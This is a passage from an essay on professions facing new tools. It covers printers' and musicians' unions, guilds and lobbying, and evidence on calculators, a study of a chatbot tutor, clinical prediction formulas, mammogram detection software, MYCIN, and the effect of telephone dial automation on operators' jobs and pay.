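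The veto preserved the printers' work for nine more years, but the machines kept improving elsewhere. In September 1973 Powers went to a trade show disguised as an apprentice and asked a salesman whether the latest equipment was worthwhile. The salesman said it would make union printers irrelevant. When Big Six struck the *Daily News* in May 1974, the paper could print two million copies a day without the union's printers, according to History of Information. When the new system arrived, Powers crumpled its first printing plate in the composing room, and the police arrested him.

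In July 1974 the union gave up its veto over automation at the *Times* and the *Daily News* in return for guaranteed lifetime work for 1,785 printers, 810 of them at the *Times*. Time's *New York Goes Modern* reported that members approved the eleven-year contract by 1,009 votes to 41. The printers also gave up the right to strike or to support other unions' strikes, and the papers stopped hiring printers.

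Publishers who could already print without the union had less reason to pay for its consent than they would have had in 1965. But a strike by one union could still lead others to strike, and memories of 1963 probably helped the printers. The guarantee was also cheaper than it looks, and the publishers knew from the start that its cost would eventually fall to nothing. If 5% of the 1,785 printers had left each year and nobody had replaced them, about 1,070 would have remained after ten years and 640 after twenty.

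The *Times* set its last issue in hot lead on 2 July 1978. Hochwald visited the composing room that month and found printers competing to show her how fast they could work the old machines, with more Linotypes nearby ready for the scrap dealer. The men had taken an eight-week course on the new equipment, taught by people they scornfully called "typists". Most of the skills they had learned in six-year apprenticeships no longer mattered. Some retrained successfully. Rudolph Stocker made advertisements on an Apple computer, and in May 2016 he became the last of the guaranteed printers to leave the paper.

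The contract therefore protected the workers but not their occupation. The ITU had about 120,000 members at its peak in the late 1960s and about 45,000 when it merged into the Communications Workers of America in 1986, according to a page from the American postal workers' union (APWU 2003). Twenty years after the contract, Big Six was no longer an independent printers' union and had no young members coming into the newspapers' composing rooms. Hochwald found that the new computer jobs went either to members of the Newspaper Guild, the union of reporters and office staff, or to people with no union. In 1965 the Guild had asked for the same veto as the printers but had to settle for a promise that it would keep jurisdiction over jobs connected with new machines, which lasted longer than the veto.

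Other unions struck similar bargains. In 1978 New York's newspaper pressmen settled a strike on terms that protected current members but let publishers shrink the workforce over six years by not replacing those who left (The Harvard Crimson, 1978). The Bureau of Labor Statistics (1971) had already described attrition agreements on the railways and a guaranteed annual wage for New York dockers.

The British clerical union Apex tried to change office jobs as word processors arrived. In 1980 it wanted employers to sign "New Technology Agreements" before they installed the machines. A. Wight set out the union's case in an article that year, which Cooper recounts for BCS, the British computing society. Wight thought word processors could relieve typists of dull work and let them do more to support managers. Many employers instead followed the rule "one terminal in, one girl out", although the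 savings typically came to only 2% to 4% of office labour costs. Secretaries' work did later move away from typing, roughly as Wight had hoped, but employers needed far fewer typists.

### The musicians who stopped recording

When films gained soundtracks in the late 1920s, American cinemas dismissed their orchestras, eliminating about 20,000 jobs. Radio stations and jukeboxes then began to play records where bands might have played. James Petrillo, president of the American Federation of Musicians, argued that the records his members made were putting them out of work.

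On 1 August 1942 the union forbade its members to make commercial records, to force a payment from the record companies. The timing was awkward because the country was at war. The companies had stockpiled recordings, and they made new ones with singers, who mostly belonged to other unions, backed by choirs instead of bands. Decca settled in September 1943. The War Labor Board ordered the musicians back to work in 1944, and President Roosevelt appealed to Petrillo that October, but Petrillo refused to end the ban. The two largest companies, RCA Victor and Columbia, gave in on 11 November 1944.

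The companies agreed to pay the union a royalty on each record, from a quarter of a cent on the cheapest to five cents on a two-dollar one. The money went into a fund that paid musicians to play free concerts in parks, schools and hospitals. Musicians who had never made a record could benefit too, which suited a union whose members had mostly lost work to records.

Congress soon weakened the arrangement. A 1946 law stopped the union from forcing radio stations to hire more musicians than they needed, and the Taft-Hartley Act of 1947 barred unions from controlling such funds. After a second recording ban, which lasted most of 1948, an independent trustee took over the payments.

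Recording musicians also objected to the fund, because their sessions paid for other people's concerts. In 1958 some recording musicians in Los Angeles formed a rival union. In 1964, twenty years after the big companies gave in, new agreements sent half of the money to the musicians who had made the records. By then many of the steady jobs in radio orchestras had gone, and NBC had disbanded its symphony orchestra in 1954. The royalty paid for many concerts, but it did not bring back the cinema and radio orchestras.

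### Did guilds hold technology back?

The historian S. R. Epstein argued in a 1998 article, *Craft Guilds, Apprenticeship, and Technological Change in Preindustrial Europe*, that guilds did more to spread skill than to block it. In his account, a master lost money on an apprentice at first and recovered it later, when the apprentice could do useful work. If apprentices could leave as soon as they had learned the trade, masters would not teach them properly. A guild could prevent this by refusing to admit anyone who had not served the full term. Trained journeymen then carried techniques from town to town. Epstein's evidence was mainly guild rules on apprenticeship, the movement of skilled workers, and the steady improvement of techniques in trades that had guilds. He accepted that guilds sometimes opposed machines, especially those that replaced skilled workers with equipment and cheap labour.

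Sheilagh Ogilvie, an economic historian, thinks this account is far too favourable to guilds. For *The European Guilds* (2019), she collected thousands of records of what guilds did over several centuries, including petitions, fines, lawsuits and entry fees. She found that guilds accepted new techniques that suited their members and fought those that threatened them. They also kept out women, Jews and many other outsiders, which is hard to explain if their purpose was to spread skill. Many trades trained people well without guilds.

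The ribbon frame, a loom on which one person could weave many ribbons at once, fits Ogilvie's argument. Ribbon weavers in several cities persuaded their governments to ban it in the seventeenth century, and the Holy Roman Emperor banned it across his territories in 1685. The ribbon makers' guild in Basel also objected, but the city council let merchants use the frame from about 1670, and Basel became one of Europe's main centres of ribbon making.

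Each kind of evidence has a bias. Guild rules describe what members were supposed to do, which masters may have ignored. Lawsuits and petitions record quarrels, so a guild that quietly adopted a new tool would leave little trace. The best test is to compare the same trade with and without an effective guild. The historian Patrick Wallis came close to this in a 2008 study of apprentices in early modern England. He found that many apprentices left before finishing their terms, yet masters kept taking new ones. That weakens Epstein's claim that training depended on guilds' power to hold apprentices to their full term.

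Epstein and Ogilvie disagree about how much good guilds did, but less about when they resisted new tools. In both accounts, guilds were most likely to oppose machines that let cheaper workers do their members' jobs. New York's printers faced a similar threat.

### Does lobbying slow the spread of technology?

Studies of single trades cannot show how much organised opposition matters overall. Comin and Hobijn (2006), in *Lobbies and Technology Diffusion*, tried to measure this with data on 20 technologies in 23 industrial countries from 1788 to 2001. Nobody has records of all the lobbying in those countries, so they looked for a pattern that lobbying should produce.

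They reasoned that producers of an old technology can delay a new one only if it is not vastly better and if politicians will listen to them. The telegraph sent a page from Chicago to New York in five minutes instead of ten days, so no lobby could have protected mail couriers from it. The telephone was less than three times as fast as the telegraph at typical tasks, so telegraph companies had a better chance of delaying it.

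| | Politicians are easy to lobby | Politicians are hard to lobby |
|---|---|---|
| New technology is only somewhat better | Slow spread | Fast spread |
| New technology is vastly better | Fast spread | Fast spread |

If lobbying matters, a country's political system should affect the spread of telephones more than that of telegrams. Comin and Hobijn used four measures of how easy politicians were to lobby: how democratic the country was, whether the military ran it, how well its courts worked, and how freely its legislature could act. They also allowed for differences in income, schooling and electricity production.

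All four measures had the effect Comin and Hobijn predicted. Democracy and good courts sped up the spread of technologies with close rivals more than the spread of others, while military rule and a legislature with few constraints slowed it more. They estimate that lobbying accounted for about half of the variation between countries in how far technologies with close rivals had spread, after removing each technology's general trend. The version published in 2009 reports the same main finding.

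The estimate of one half is weaker than it sounds, because the study attributes to lobbying any extra effect that politics had on technologies with close rivals. A military government might neglect telephones for other reasons, such as wanting to control what people say to one another. When the analysis allowed for each country's lasting tendency to favour or neglect technologies with close rivals, the effects of democracy and military rule fell by about half and could have been due to chance, but the effect of the legislature remained. The measure of courts came entirely from the early 1980s, although the study covered two centuries.

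One of their historical examples also has problems. They note that China had only 829 kilometres of railway at the end of the nineteenth century, while Portugal, a far smaller country, had almost three times as much. They blame China's boat owners and the officials who profited from river transport, and argue that Portugal had no navigable rivers and so no boat owners to object. But boats had long carried wine down the Douro and goods along the Tagus. China's government had other reasons to distrust railways, including the fear that foreign powers would use them to extend their control.

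Comin and Hobijn mainly studied companies, such as canal and telegraph firms, and included no unions or professional bodies. They expected producers to lobby effectively only when there were few of them, each with a large investment to protect. By that reasoning, small ribbon weavers should have had little influence, but their guilds helped them win a ban across the Holy Roman Empire.

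## What happened when a profession's doubts were tested?

Comin and Hobijn had to infer the effect of resistance from national statistics. Doubts about a tool itself are easier to test, because researchers can give the tool to one class or clinic, withhold it from another and compare the results. Researchers have made roughly this kind of comparison for calculators in schools, formulas that predict how patients will fare, software that marks suspicious spots on mammograms, and MYCIN, a 1970s program that chose antibiotics.

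Teachers' fears about calculators turned out to be mostly unfounded. Clinicians seldom used the formulas, though the formulas usually predicted at least as well as the clinicians did. Radiologists widely adopted the mammogram software, but it did not make them more accurate. MYCIN scored higher than specialists in a blind test, but no hospital ever used it for routine care. These four cases were picked for their differences, so they can't show which outcome is most common.

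### Calculators in the classroom

By the late 1970s most American children had access to a calculator outside school, and many teachers worried that pupils who relied on one would never learn arithmetic. *Using Calculators in Pre-College Education* (Suydam, 1981) summarised a 1979 survey of 194 Missouri teachers. It found that 84% thought schools should have calculators available, but only 35% had used them in mathematics lessons. An average of 80% wanted children to master the four basic operations before using calculators, and 43% expected calculators to weaken pupils' ability to compute. Teachers who had never used calculators in class mostly knew of two uses for them: doing the calculation, which they thought defeated the purpose of the lesson, and checking answers worked out on paper.

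The National Council of Teachers of Mathematics (NCTM), the teachers' professional body, was keener. In *An Agenda for Action* (1980), it recommended that schools make full use of calculators and computers in every grade. It also said that young children should do much of their early number work without calculators, and that pupils should use them when the effort of a long computation outweighed what they would learn from it. NCTM had surveyed opinion first and knew that support was lukewarm. Suydam reports that 54% of educators wanted more emphasis on calculators in the 1980s, as did about half of classroom teachers and 36% of parents and school board members. Two-thirds of the educators and 88% of the parents and board members thought pupils should learn the paper methods before using a calculator.

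In April 1986 a small group of teachers demonstrated outside NCTM's annual conference in Washington. One of their signs read "The Button's Nothin' Till the Brain's Trained". According to Rothman (1986), in *Math*, their leader was John Saxon, an Oklahoma textbook publisher. Saxon had a stake in the policy, since his books relied on steady practice of basic skills. NCTM still adopted a policy that schools should build calculators into mathematics at all levels and spend the time saved on reasoning and problem solving. Two years later it asked the heads of the state school systems to endorse calculators in lessons and examinations. Mathis (1988), in *Using Calculators in Math Courses Doesn’t Add Up, Some Chiefs Say*, reports that the request led to the longest debate of the chiefs' meeting, and that Indiana's chief suggested schools should drill pupils better.

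By 1986, many studies had tested the fear that calculators would weaken pupils' paper-and-pencil skills. Ray Hembree and Donald Dessart (1986) combined 79 studies in a meta-analysis, which puts results on a common scale and averages them. If pupils with calculators average 74 on a test, pupils without them average 72, and the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores spread, is 10, the effect is 2 ÷ 10 = 0.2. Hembree and Dessart found that average pupils who used calculators alongside ordinary lessons kept their paper-and-pencil skills, and often improved them, in every grade except the fourth. In that grade, when pupils are nine or ten, sustained calculator use seemed to hold average pupils back.

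Aimee Ellington (2003) combined 54 more recent studies. Pupils who used calculators in both lessons and tests improved at calculation and problem solving. When the tests did not allow calculators, the results were mixed, but she found no sign that calculators had hindered pupils' skills.

Many of these experiments were short, and the calculators usually supplemented ordinary teaching, so the results are weak evidence about a child who uses a calculator for years instead of learning the multiplication tables. Bethany Rittle-Johnson and Alexander Kmicikewycz of Vanderbilt University studied a closer case, in which elementary school pupils practised multiplication with or without a calculator. According to Education Week (2008), pupils with calculators got through more problems and made fewer errors, but the calculators had a negative effect on those who struggled with multiplication. A shorter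 report in the same publication, *The Calculator Question* (Cavanagh, 2008), instead describes the effect as either a benefit or no impact. In both reports, the result depended on how well pupils already knew their multiplication facts.

The teachers who predicted a general loss of arithmetic were therefore wrong, but those who only wanted children to learn arithmetic facts first had a reasonable case. Many schools followed the cautious teachers. NCES's *Calculators and Computers* (1992) reports that 47% of fourth-graders and 22% of eighth-graders had teachers who never asked them to use a calculator in mathematics. Only 3% of fourth-graders could use one freely.

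### A chatbot that gave away the answers

A calculator does the arithmetic after the pupil has decided what to calculate, but a chatbot can produce the whole solution. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani et al., 2024) reports an experiment on how this affects learning, with nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish high school. After a teacher had reviewed a topic, some pupils practised with only their books and notes, others with a program much like ChatGPT, and a third group with a tutoring version that gave hints without revealing the answer. All then took a test without help.

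Pupils with the ordinary chatbot solved 48% more practice problems correctly than pupils who practised alone, and pupils with the tutoring version solved 127% more. On the test, the chatbot group scored 17% worse than pupils who had practised alone, and the tutoring group scored about the same as them. These are relative changes, so if pupils practising alone had solved 30 of 100 practice problems, the chatbot group would have solved about 44 and the tutoring group about 68. If pupils who practised alone had then scored 30 on the test, the chatbot group would have scored about 25.

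Many pupils simply asked the ordinary chatbot for the answer, but KQED's *Kids Who Use ChatGPT as a Study Assistant Do Worse on Tests* reports that it solved the problems correctly only about half the time. Its errors came mostly from choosing a wrong method. The tutoring version had the correct solutions and teachers' notes on common mistakes. Current models make far fewer errors in school mathematics, so the harm from wrong answers may have shrunk, but a more reliable chatbot also makes copying more tempting.

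Teachers who worried about chatbots had better evidence than those who worried about calculators, at least when pupils used the chatbot without restrictions. The tutoring version did no measurable harm, but it brought no gain on the test either. How well pupils did with the tool was a poor guide to how much they had learned.

Results from other settings differ. Gregory Kestin, Kelly Miller and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised trial with 194 physics students at Harvard. Each student studied one topic with a carefully designed AI tutor and another in a class built around group problem-solving. With the tutor, students learned more than twice as much in less time. The students attended a very selective university, and the instructors had written the tutor's step-by-step guidance, so the result may not carry over to a typical 15-year-old with an ordinary chatbot. *Faster Completion, Less Learning*,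 a June 2026 working paper described by FutureEd, deals partly with word problems, and its title resembles the Turkish finding. One of its researchers worried that pupils might also be surrendering their thinking to AI in writing and science. FutureEd cautions that a single study can't settle how much pupils use AI for schoolwork or how much it harms them.

### The formula and the clinician

Psychologists and psychiatrists often have to make predictions, such as whether a patient will recover or a prisoner will reoffend. They can weigh the facts in their heads or put them into a formula based on past cases. In 1954 Paul Meehl, a psychologist at the University of Minnesota who also treated patients, published a book comparing the two methods. In nearly all of the about 20 studies he found, the formula did as well as the experts or better, though it often used less information.

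Lewis Goldberg (1965) devised such a formula to distinguish patients with a psychosis, who lose touch with reality, from those with a neurosis, an older term for conditions such as severe anxiety. The patients had filled in the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory, a questionnaire of more than 500 true-or-false statements that produces scores on several scales. The average person scores 50 on each. Goldberg's rule was to add three of the scores (L, Pa and Sc), subtract two others (Hy and Pt), and call the patient psychotic if the result was 45 or more. The two patients below are invented.

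| Scale | Roughly what a high score suggests | Patient A | Patient B |
|---|---|---|---|
| L | Presents an unrealistically good picture of themselves | 50 | 45 |
| Pa | Suspicion of other people | +70 | +55 |
| Sc | Strange thoughts and experiences | +80 | +60 |
| Hy | Physical complaints under stress | −60 | −75 |
| Pt | Worry and compulsive habits | −65 | −80 |
| Total | | 75: psychosis | 5: neurosis |

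Goldberg compared the rule with 29 clinicians on 861 patients. The rule agreed with the patients' diagnoses 70% of the time, compared with 62% for the average clinician and 67% for the best. Other clinicians had made those diagnoses, so the rule was partly predicting professional opinion.

A sum this crude can do better than a trained person because it applies the same rule to every patient. A clinician may give suspicion more weight on Monday than on Thursday, or let one vivid detail outweigh the rest. Clinicians also seldom learn whether their predictions were right, so they have little chance to correct themselves.

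*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) combined 136 studies comparing clinicians' predictions about health and behaviour with those made by formulas. Formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. They did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, and clinicians did substantially better in 6% to 16%. In the rest the two were about equal. More experienced clinicians did not close the gap, and clinicians did worse relative to the formulas when they had interviewed the person.

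Clinicians objected that statistics describe groups, while a doctor treats an individual. Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl (1989) replied that anyone forced to play Russian roulette just once would still prefer one bullet in the revolver to five. Clinicians also objected that a formula misses unusual facts. Meehl himself had given the classic example of a formula that correctly predicts that a professor goes to the cinema every Friday but doesn't account for the professor's newly broken leg. He agreed that a clinician should overrule the formula in such a case. But if clinicians were good at spotting broken legs, they would have won more of the 136 comparisons, at least where they had extra information, so they probably see exceptions too often.

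Meehl complained in 1986 that his book had changed practice very little. Grove and Meehl, in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, suggested that some clinicians feared for their jobs or their self-respect, and that others thought formulas dehumanised patients. They put much of the blame on poor training in statistics. The fear for jobs concerns jurisdiction, because a clerk could add up Goldberg's five scores. Meehl and Grove had spent years arguing for formulas, so their view of their opponents' motives should be discounted somewhat.

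Clinicians also had practical reasons not to use formulas. A formula answers only the question it was built for, and most of the decisions a therapist makes in a week had no formula. A formula based on patients in one hospital may work less well in another, so someone has to check it there. The gain is also hard to notice. If a clinician judges 60 of 100 patients correctly and a formula would have judged 66 correctly, the clinician would have to follow up all 100 to discover the six extra mistakes. Lenders, who can see every unpaid loan in their accounts, adopted credit-scoring formulas much more readily.

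### Software that radiologists wanted

In 1998 the US Food and Drug Administration approved computer-aided detection software for screening mammograms, the breast X-rays used to look for cancer in women without symptoms. The radiologist first read the images alone. The software then marked spots with features typical of cancer, such as clusters of tiny bright specks, and the radiologist looked again before deciding whether to call the woman back for more tests.

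American radiologists had good reasons to want this. A second radiologist finds some small cancers that the first one misses, but few practices could afford two readers for every mammogram, and the software seemed likely to provide some of the same benefit at a lower cost. Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, also paid extra for mammograms read with the software. By 2008 radiologists were using it for about three-quarters of screening mammograms in Medicare patients.

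*Influence of computer-aided detection on performance of screening mammography* (Fenton, Taplin and colleagues, 2007) covered 43 facilities from 1998 to 2002, seven of which installed computer-aided detection software in that period. The study included 429,345 mammograms from 222,135 women, of whom 2,351 were diagnosed with cancer within a year of screening. At the seven facilities, the share of women without cancer who received a false alarm rose from 9.8% to 12.8% after the software was installed. The biopsy rate rose by 19.7%, according to Contemporary OB/GYN's *Computer-aided detection reduces mammogram accuracy*, while the cancer detection rate did not change.

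Some of the researchers had ties to R2 Technologies, which made the first approved system, so a bias against the software is unlikely. Ferris Hall, who wrote an editorial on the study, called the results surprising and disappointing, according to MDedge's *Computer-Aided Detection Cut Mammogram Accuracy*. Joshua Fenton thought it unfortunate that the software had spread so widely before anyone was certain of its benefits. But the researchers had not assigned facilities at random. The seven facilities that used the software were also still new to it, so its defenders could argue that radiologists would improve with practice.

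Two studies in 2008 were more favourable. AuntMinnie's *Study finds that CAD improves mammography's sensitivity* reports that in a study by Gromet's group, the software helped a single reader catch more cancers with only a small rise in the number of women called back. *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008) describes a British trial with 31,057 women, most of whom had their mammograms read both by two radiologists and by one with the software. Two radiologists found 199 of 227 cancers and one with the software found 198, though the software led to slightly more callbacks. The trial did not include a radiologist working alone, so it could not directly measure what the software added.

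Constance Lehman and colleagues (2015) then looked at how the software performed after years of use, with digital mammograms instead of film. They studied 625,625 mammograms that 271 radiologists had read at 66 facilities between 2003 and 2009. Radiologists found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 mammograms both with and without the software, and the rate of false alarms was also almost the same. The 107 radiologists who used the software only some of the time were, on average, more likely to miss a cancer when using it. Lehman's group estimated that the software added more than $400 million a year in costs. This was not a randomised trial either, but it largely answers the objection that radiologists only needed practice.

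A likely reason for the failure is that nearly all the marks were false. Suppose the software put two marks on the average woman's images and five women in every 1,000 had cancer. For every 1,000 women, a radiologist would look at 2,000 marks. Perhaps ten would show a cancer, and the radiologist would already have seen most of those cancers. Some radiologists probably learned to ignore the marks, and others may have been reassured when the software left a real cancer unmarked. Newer AI programs for mammograms work differently and have had their own trials.

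It was reasonable for radiologists to try a tool that could partly replace a second reader. Medicare could have made the extra payment depend on a trial like the British one, but it paid for any use of the software, and practices that had bought it had little reason to find out whether it worked.

### MYCIN's unused advice

Researchers at Stanford University developed MYCIN in the 1970s to advise doctors on which antibiotics to give patients with serious infections. It used several hundred rules that specialists had helped to write. Under one rule in *Details of the Consultation System*, if an unidentified bacterium is rod-shaped, grows with oxygen and tests negative on a standard stain, there is strong evidence (0.8 on a scale from −1 to 1) that it belongs to the family that includes *E. coli*.

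The builders tested MYCIN three times. In the first two tests, infection specialists approved of about 75% of its advice on blood infections. According to *The Problem of Evaluation*, this disappointed the team, but the specialists knew they were judging a computer and seemed to apply stricter standards. Nobody knew what score a human expert would have received from the same judges.

*An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) describes the third test, which dealt with both problems. A physician who did not know MYCIN's methods picked ten difficult cases of meningitis, an infection of the membranes around the brain. MYCIN, five Stanford specialists, a trainee specialist, a resident and a medical student each prescribed treatment from the same written summaries. The researchers added the treatment each patient had actually received, then put the ten prescriptions for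 each case in the same format and in random order. Eight specialists from other institutions rated them without knowing that a computer had written one, so each prescriber received 80 ratings.

| Prescriber | Ratings of "acceptable", out of 80 | Cases where most judges approved, out of 10 | Cases where the treatment missed a treatable infection |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Highest-rated Stanford specialist | 50 (62.5%) | 5 | 1 |
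| The patients' own doctors | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
| Lowest-rated Stanford specialist | 34 (42.5%) | 3 | 0 |
| Medical student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN was only two ratings ahead of the best specialist, which could easily be luck with ten cases. But the five specialists averaged 55.5%, so the test is good evidence that MYCIN was at least about as good as they were. The patients' own doctors also treated every infection, but by giving several broad antibiotics at once, often more than the patient needed. MYCIN was more selective, and in one case it prescribed penicillin alone. The judges split evenly over whether that was enough. The study did not measure whether patients would have recovered faster.

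The team had planned to try MYCIN on the hospital wards, but it never did, and it stopped developing the program's knowledge of infections in 1978. *Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems*, a chapter of a book the builders published in 1984, explains that they held MYCIN back because they were sure doctors would not use it. Doctors therefore never got the chance to reject it in practice, although people sometimes blame their hostility or fear of lawsuits for its not being used. Yu and colleagues did list legal questions and doctors' acceptance among the matters still to be settled.

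MYCIN's builders thought most doctors were satisfied with how they chose antibiotics, even though studies had found that they often chose badly. A doctor who wanted the program's advice would have had to find a free terminal, log on and type answers to a long series of questions. Many of the answers were laboratory results that other Stanford computers already held. MYCIN ran on a shared research machine, and when that was busy a consultation could last from 30 minutes to an hour. The doctor could not begin by describing the patient and had to wait until the program's questions reached the crucial symptom.

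The builders also had reasons to stop working on MYCIN. Two of their infection experts were leaving Stanford, it was hard to raise money to extend a program that already worked well, and they wanted to try better designs. Without anyone to update it, MYCIN soon went out of date, as a new generation of antibiotics changed the treatment of several common infections within five years. Any hospital that adopted it would have needed to pay specialists to keep revising the rules, a cost that later became a problem for accountants' expert systems too.

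These explanations come from the builders, who had an interest in blaming the terminal rather than their program. But their next program provides a rough check. ONCOCIN, which advised on chemotherapy, went into limited use at Stanford's cancer clinic in May 1981. The team had asked the clinic's doctors what they wanted before writing it. It replaced a form that doctors already had to fill in by hand, and took only five to seven minutes per patient. Doctors could learn it in half an hour and were free to change its recommendations. Its task was also easier than MYCIN's, because the treatment plans for its patients were already written down.

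## Who gained and who lost when an occupation was remade?

ONCOCIN took over a form and left the clinic's doctors in their jobs. Other tools have taken over an occupation's main task, and even then the occupation can continue under the same name. The United States census counted about 135,000 operators in the telephone industry in 1920 and about 153,000 in 1940, although by then 60% of the telephones in the Bell system, the country's dominant network, had dials that let callers make their own local connections. But the number of operators who were young white American-born women, the group that had done most of the work, fell from about 92,000 to 42,000, according to figures in Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), *Answering the Call of Automation*.

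When a tool takes over some of an occupation's tasks, the number of jobs, the pay and the mix of people who hold the jobs can change in different ways. The number of jobs depends largely on how much more customers buy when the work gets cheaper, and pay depends largely on which tasks remain.

### When a faster tool means more jobs

The price elasticity of demand, e, measures how strongly buyers respond to a change in price. A 1% price cut raises sales by about 2% if e is 2, and by about 0.5% if e is 0.5.

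Suppose 100 people each make 10 picture frames a week, the frames sell for $40, and labour is the only cost. A new tool then lets each person make 40 frames a week. If competition forces the sellers to pass on the whole saving, the effect on jobs follows in three steps:

- The price falls to a quarter, or $10.
- Sales rise to (1/4)^(−e) = 4^e times their old level.
- Each worker makes four times as much, so the number of jobs changes by 4^e ÷ 4 = 4^(e − 1).

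| Elasticity (e) | Frames sold per week | Workers needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2,000 | 50 |
| 1 | 4,000 | 100 |
| 1.5 | 8,000 | 200 |

Jobs therefore grow only if e is above 1. In practice the condition is stricter, because labour is rarely the only cost. If wood and glass account for $20 of the original $40 price, the tool cuts the labour cost from $20 to $5 but the price only to $25. At an elasticity of 1.5, sales then rise to about 2,020 frames, which 51 people can make. About half the workers lose their jobs, whereas their number would have doubled if labour had been the only cost. If the owner keeps the saving and leaves the price at $40, sales stay at 1,000 and 25 workers are enough.

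The elasticity of demand can also change as a product gets cheaper. The economist James Bessen points out that machines removed about 98% of the labour needed to make a yard of cotton cloth during the nineteenth century, yet the number of American weavers grew. Most people had owned very few clothes and bought far more when cloth became cheap. By the middle of the twentieth century, people had most of the cloth they wanted, so further gains in speed mainly eliminated jobs.

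The formula counts jobs and doesn't show who fills them. The 200 frame-makers in the last row might include none of the original 100, if the tool suits people with different skills who will work for less.

### Which tasks remain

In a model by the economists David Autor and Neil Thompson (*Expertise*, 2025), an occupation's tasks range from easy to hard, and each worker must be able to do every task that machines have not taken over. If machines take over the hard tasks, people who could not do them can enter the occupation, so employment rises and pay falls. If machines take over the easy tasks, the remaining work is harder and better paid, and fewer people can do it. All these changes are relative to the average occupation.

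Their main example compares accounting clerks with inventory clerks, who both did a great deal of routine work that computers could take over. Besides routine bookkeeping, accounting clerks had to solve problems, such as working out why two sets of figures disagreed. Inventory clerks lost some of their harder work, including calculating prices and compiling inventories, but still counted, weighed and shelved goods.

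| | Jobs, 1980 | Jobs, 2018 | Hourly pay, 1980 | Hourly pay, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bookkeepers, accounting and auditing clerks | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | $13.07 | $18.17 |
| Stock and inventory clerks | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | $14.30 | $12.43 |

After adjusting for inflation, inventory clerks earned slightly more than accounting clerks in 1980, but about a third less than them by 2018.

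Other causes may have contributed. The Conference Board's *Decline in office and administrative support work suggests certain tasks and skills* (2022) attributes the recent growth in stock clerks' jobs to online shopping. Extra demand alone should have raised their pay, but their pay fell, which suggests that the work had also become easier to enter. The case of the accounting clerks is harder to interpret. Autor and Thompson assume that demand is elastic, but they accept that employers may have needed fewer clerks once each could do more.

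A rise in average pay also doesn't mean that anyone got a raise. Suppose an office has five clerks on $10 an hour who enter data and five on $16 who investigate errors. If software replaces the first five, average pay rises from $13 to $16, although nobody earns more and half the staff are out of work. Autor and Thompson tried to separate this effect from real increases for the people who stayed. Their results suggest that both occurred, but the data were too imprecise to determine how much each mattered.

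To test the idea more widely, they compared US government job descriptions from 1977 and 2018 for 303 occupations. They counted a task as removed if nothing in the later description had a similar meaning, as with file clerks punching data onto cards. They judged how much expertise a task needs from the words that describe it, treating rare words that belong to one field, such as an electrician's "conduit", as a sign of specialised knowledge. The measure is crude and works badly for managers, whose descriptions contain vague phrases such as "prepare plans". But in 2018 it accounted for about half of the variation in pay between occupations.

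When an occupation's average expertise score rose by a tenth of a standard deviation over a decade, its pay grew about 2% more than otherwise and its employment about 5% less. Occupations that gained tasks, however, tended to gain both jobs and pay. The link between expertise and pay is statistically solid, but changes in expertise explain only about 4% of the differences in pay growth between occupations.

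The evidence on jobs is weaker. Autor and Thompson also used the routine tasks of 1977 to predict which occupations would become more expert as computers spread. Those occupations did have higher pay. They also had lower employment, but that result appeared only when the researchers dropped four rapidly shrinking occupations, including telephone operators. In their model, every occupation keeps some tasks that machines can't do, and these four came close to having none. The test also left out bank tellers, because the researchers' software had classified all of tellers' tasks as routine. Telephone operators and bank tellers are two of the best-known cases of automation, so their histories need separate treatment.

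### The women at the switchboard

A telephone operator connected a call by plugging a wire into the right socket on a board. The work grew faster than the number of subscribers, because each new one might want to call any of the others. A hundred subscribers can form 4,950 pairs, and 10,000 can form about 50 million. In large cities, some calls needed several operators, and the Bell companies' wage bills rose sharply. With mechanical switching, the caller turned a dial, which sent electrical pulses that moved equipment at the exchange to the right line.

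AT&T, the Bell system's parent company, began recommending dial service for large cities in 1917. Its regional companies adopted it at different times, and the system did not complete the change until 1978. Lawrence, Massachusetts, changed over in 1924, and Lowell, a similar town ten miles away, in 1939. These accidents of timing let Feigenbaum and Gross compare cities with and without dials. They studied about 2,850 places with at most 100,000 people, of which 261 had changed over by 1940. The number of young operators fell by 50% to 80% immediately after a city changed over, which removed about 2% of all jobs held by young white American-born women.

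Women are usually hard to follow through old census records because most changed their surnames when they married. Feigenbaum and Gross solved this with family trees that people had built on a genealogy website. They traced about 27,000 operators from one census to the next and compared them with working women of similar age and background from the same neighbourhoods.

Ten years later, operators whose exchanges had switched to dials were 8 percentage points less likely to still be operators than those in other cities. Those over 25, the oldest group, suffered most. They were about 7 points less likely to be working at all, which accounts for more than half of the operator jobs lost in that age group. Among women of all ages who still worked, those in the dial cities were in occupations that paid about 5% less. This estimate is based on each occupation's typical earnings in 1940, so it excludes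 any pay cuts within an occupation.

In 1933 the Women's Bureau, a government agency, reported a similar pattern among 78 operators who had lost their jobs to dials in two cities. A year later the telephone company had taken back 18 and other employers had hired 33, leaving more than a third without a job. Many of those who found work had been unemployed for a while and earned less than before.

Women who were too young to have been operators did much better. In cities that changed over, the share of young white American-born women with jobs was almost the same as it would otherwise have been. Office and restaurant work made up most of the difference:

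| Occupation | Change in its share of young women's jobs, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Telephone operator | −1.5 |
| Typist, stenographer or secretary | +0.5 |
| Restaurant worker | +0.8 |

The new office jobs paid about as well as switchboard work, but restaurant work paid less, and the youngest women, aged 16 to 20, were the most likely to end up there. Most of the extra secretarial jobs were in local industries that had not employed secretaries before. Feigenbaum and Gross suggest that doctors and lawyers may have wanted stenographers for years but could not compete with the telephone company for staff.

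The estimate of young women's employment is too imprecise to rule out a fall as large as the loss of operator jobs, though such a fall is unlikely. Wages could also have changed by 10% in either direction without the data showing it. In the cities the Depression hit hardest, young women's employment did fall after the switch to dials, so the recovery seems to have depended on employers who were ready to hire.

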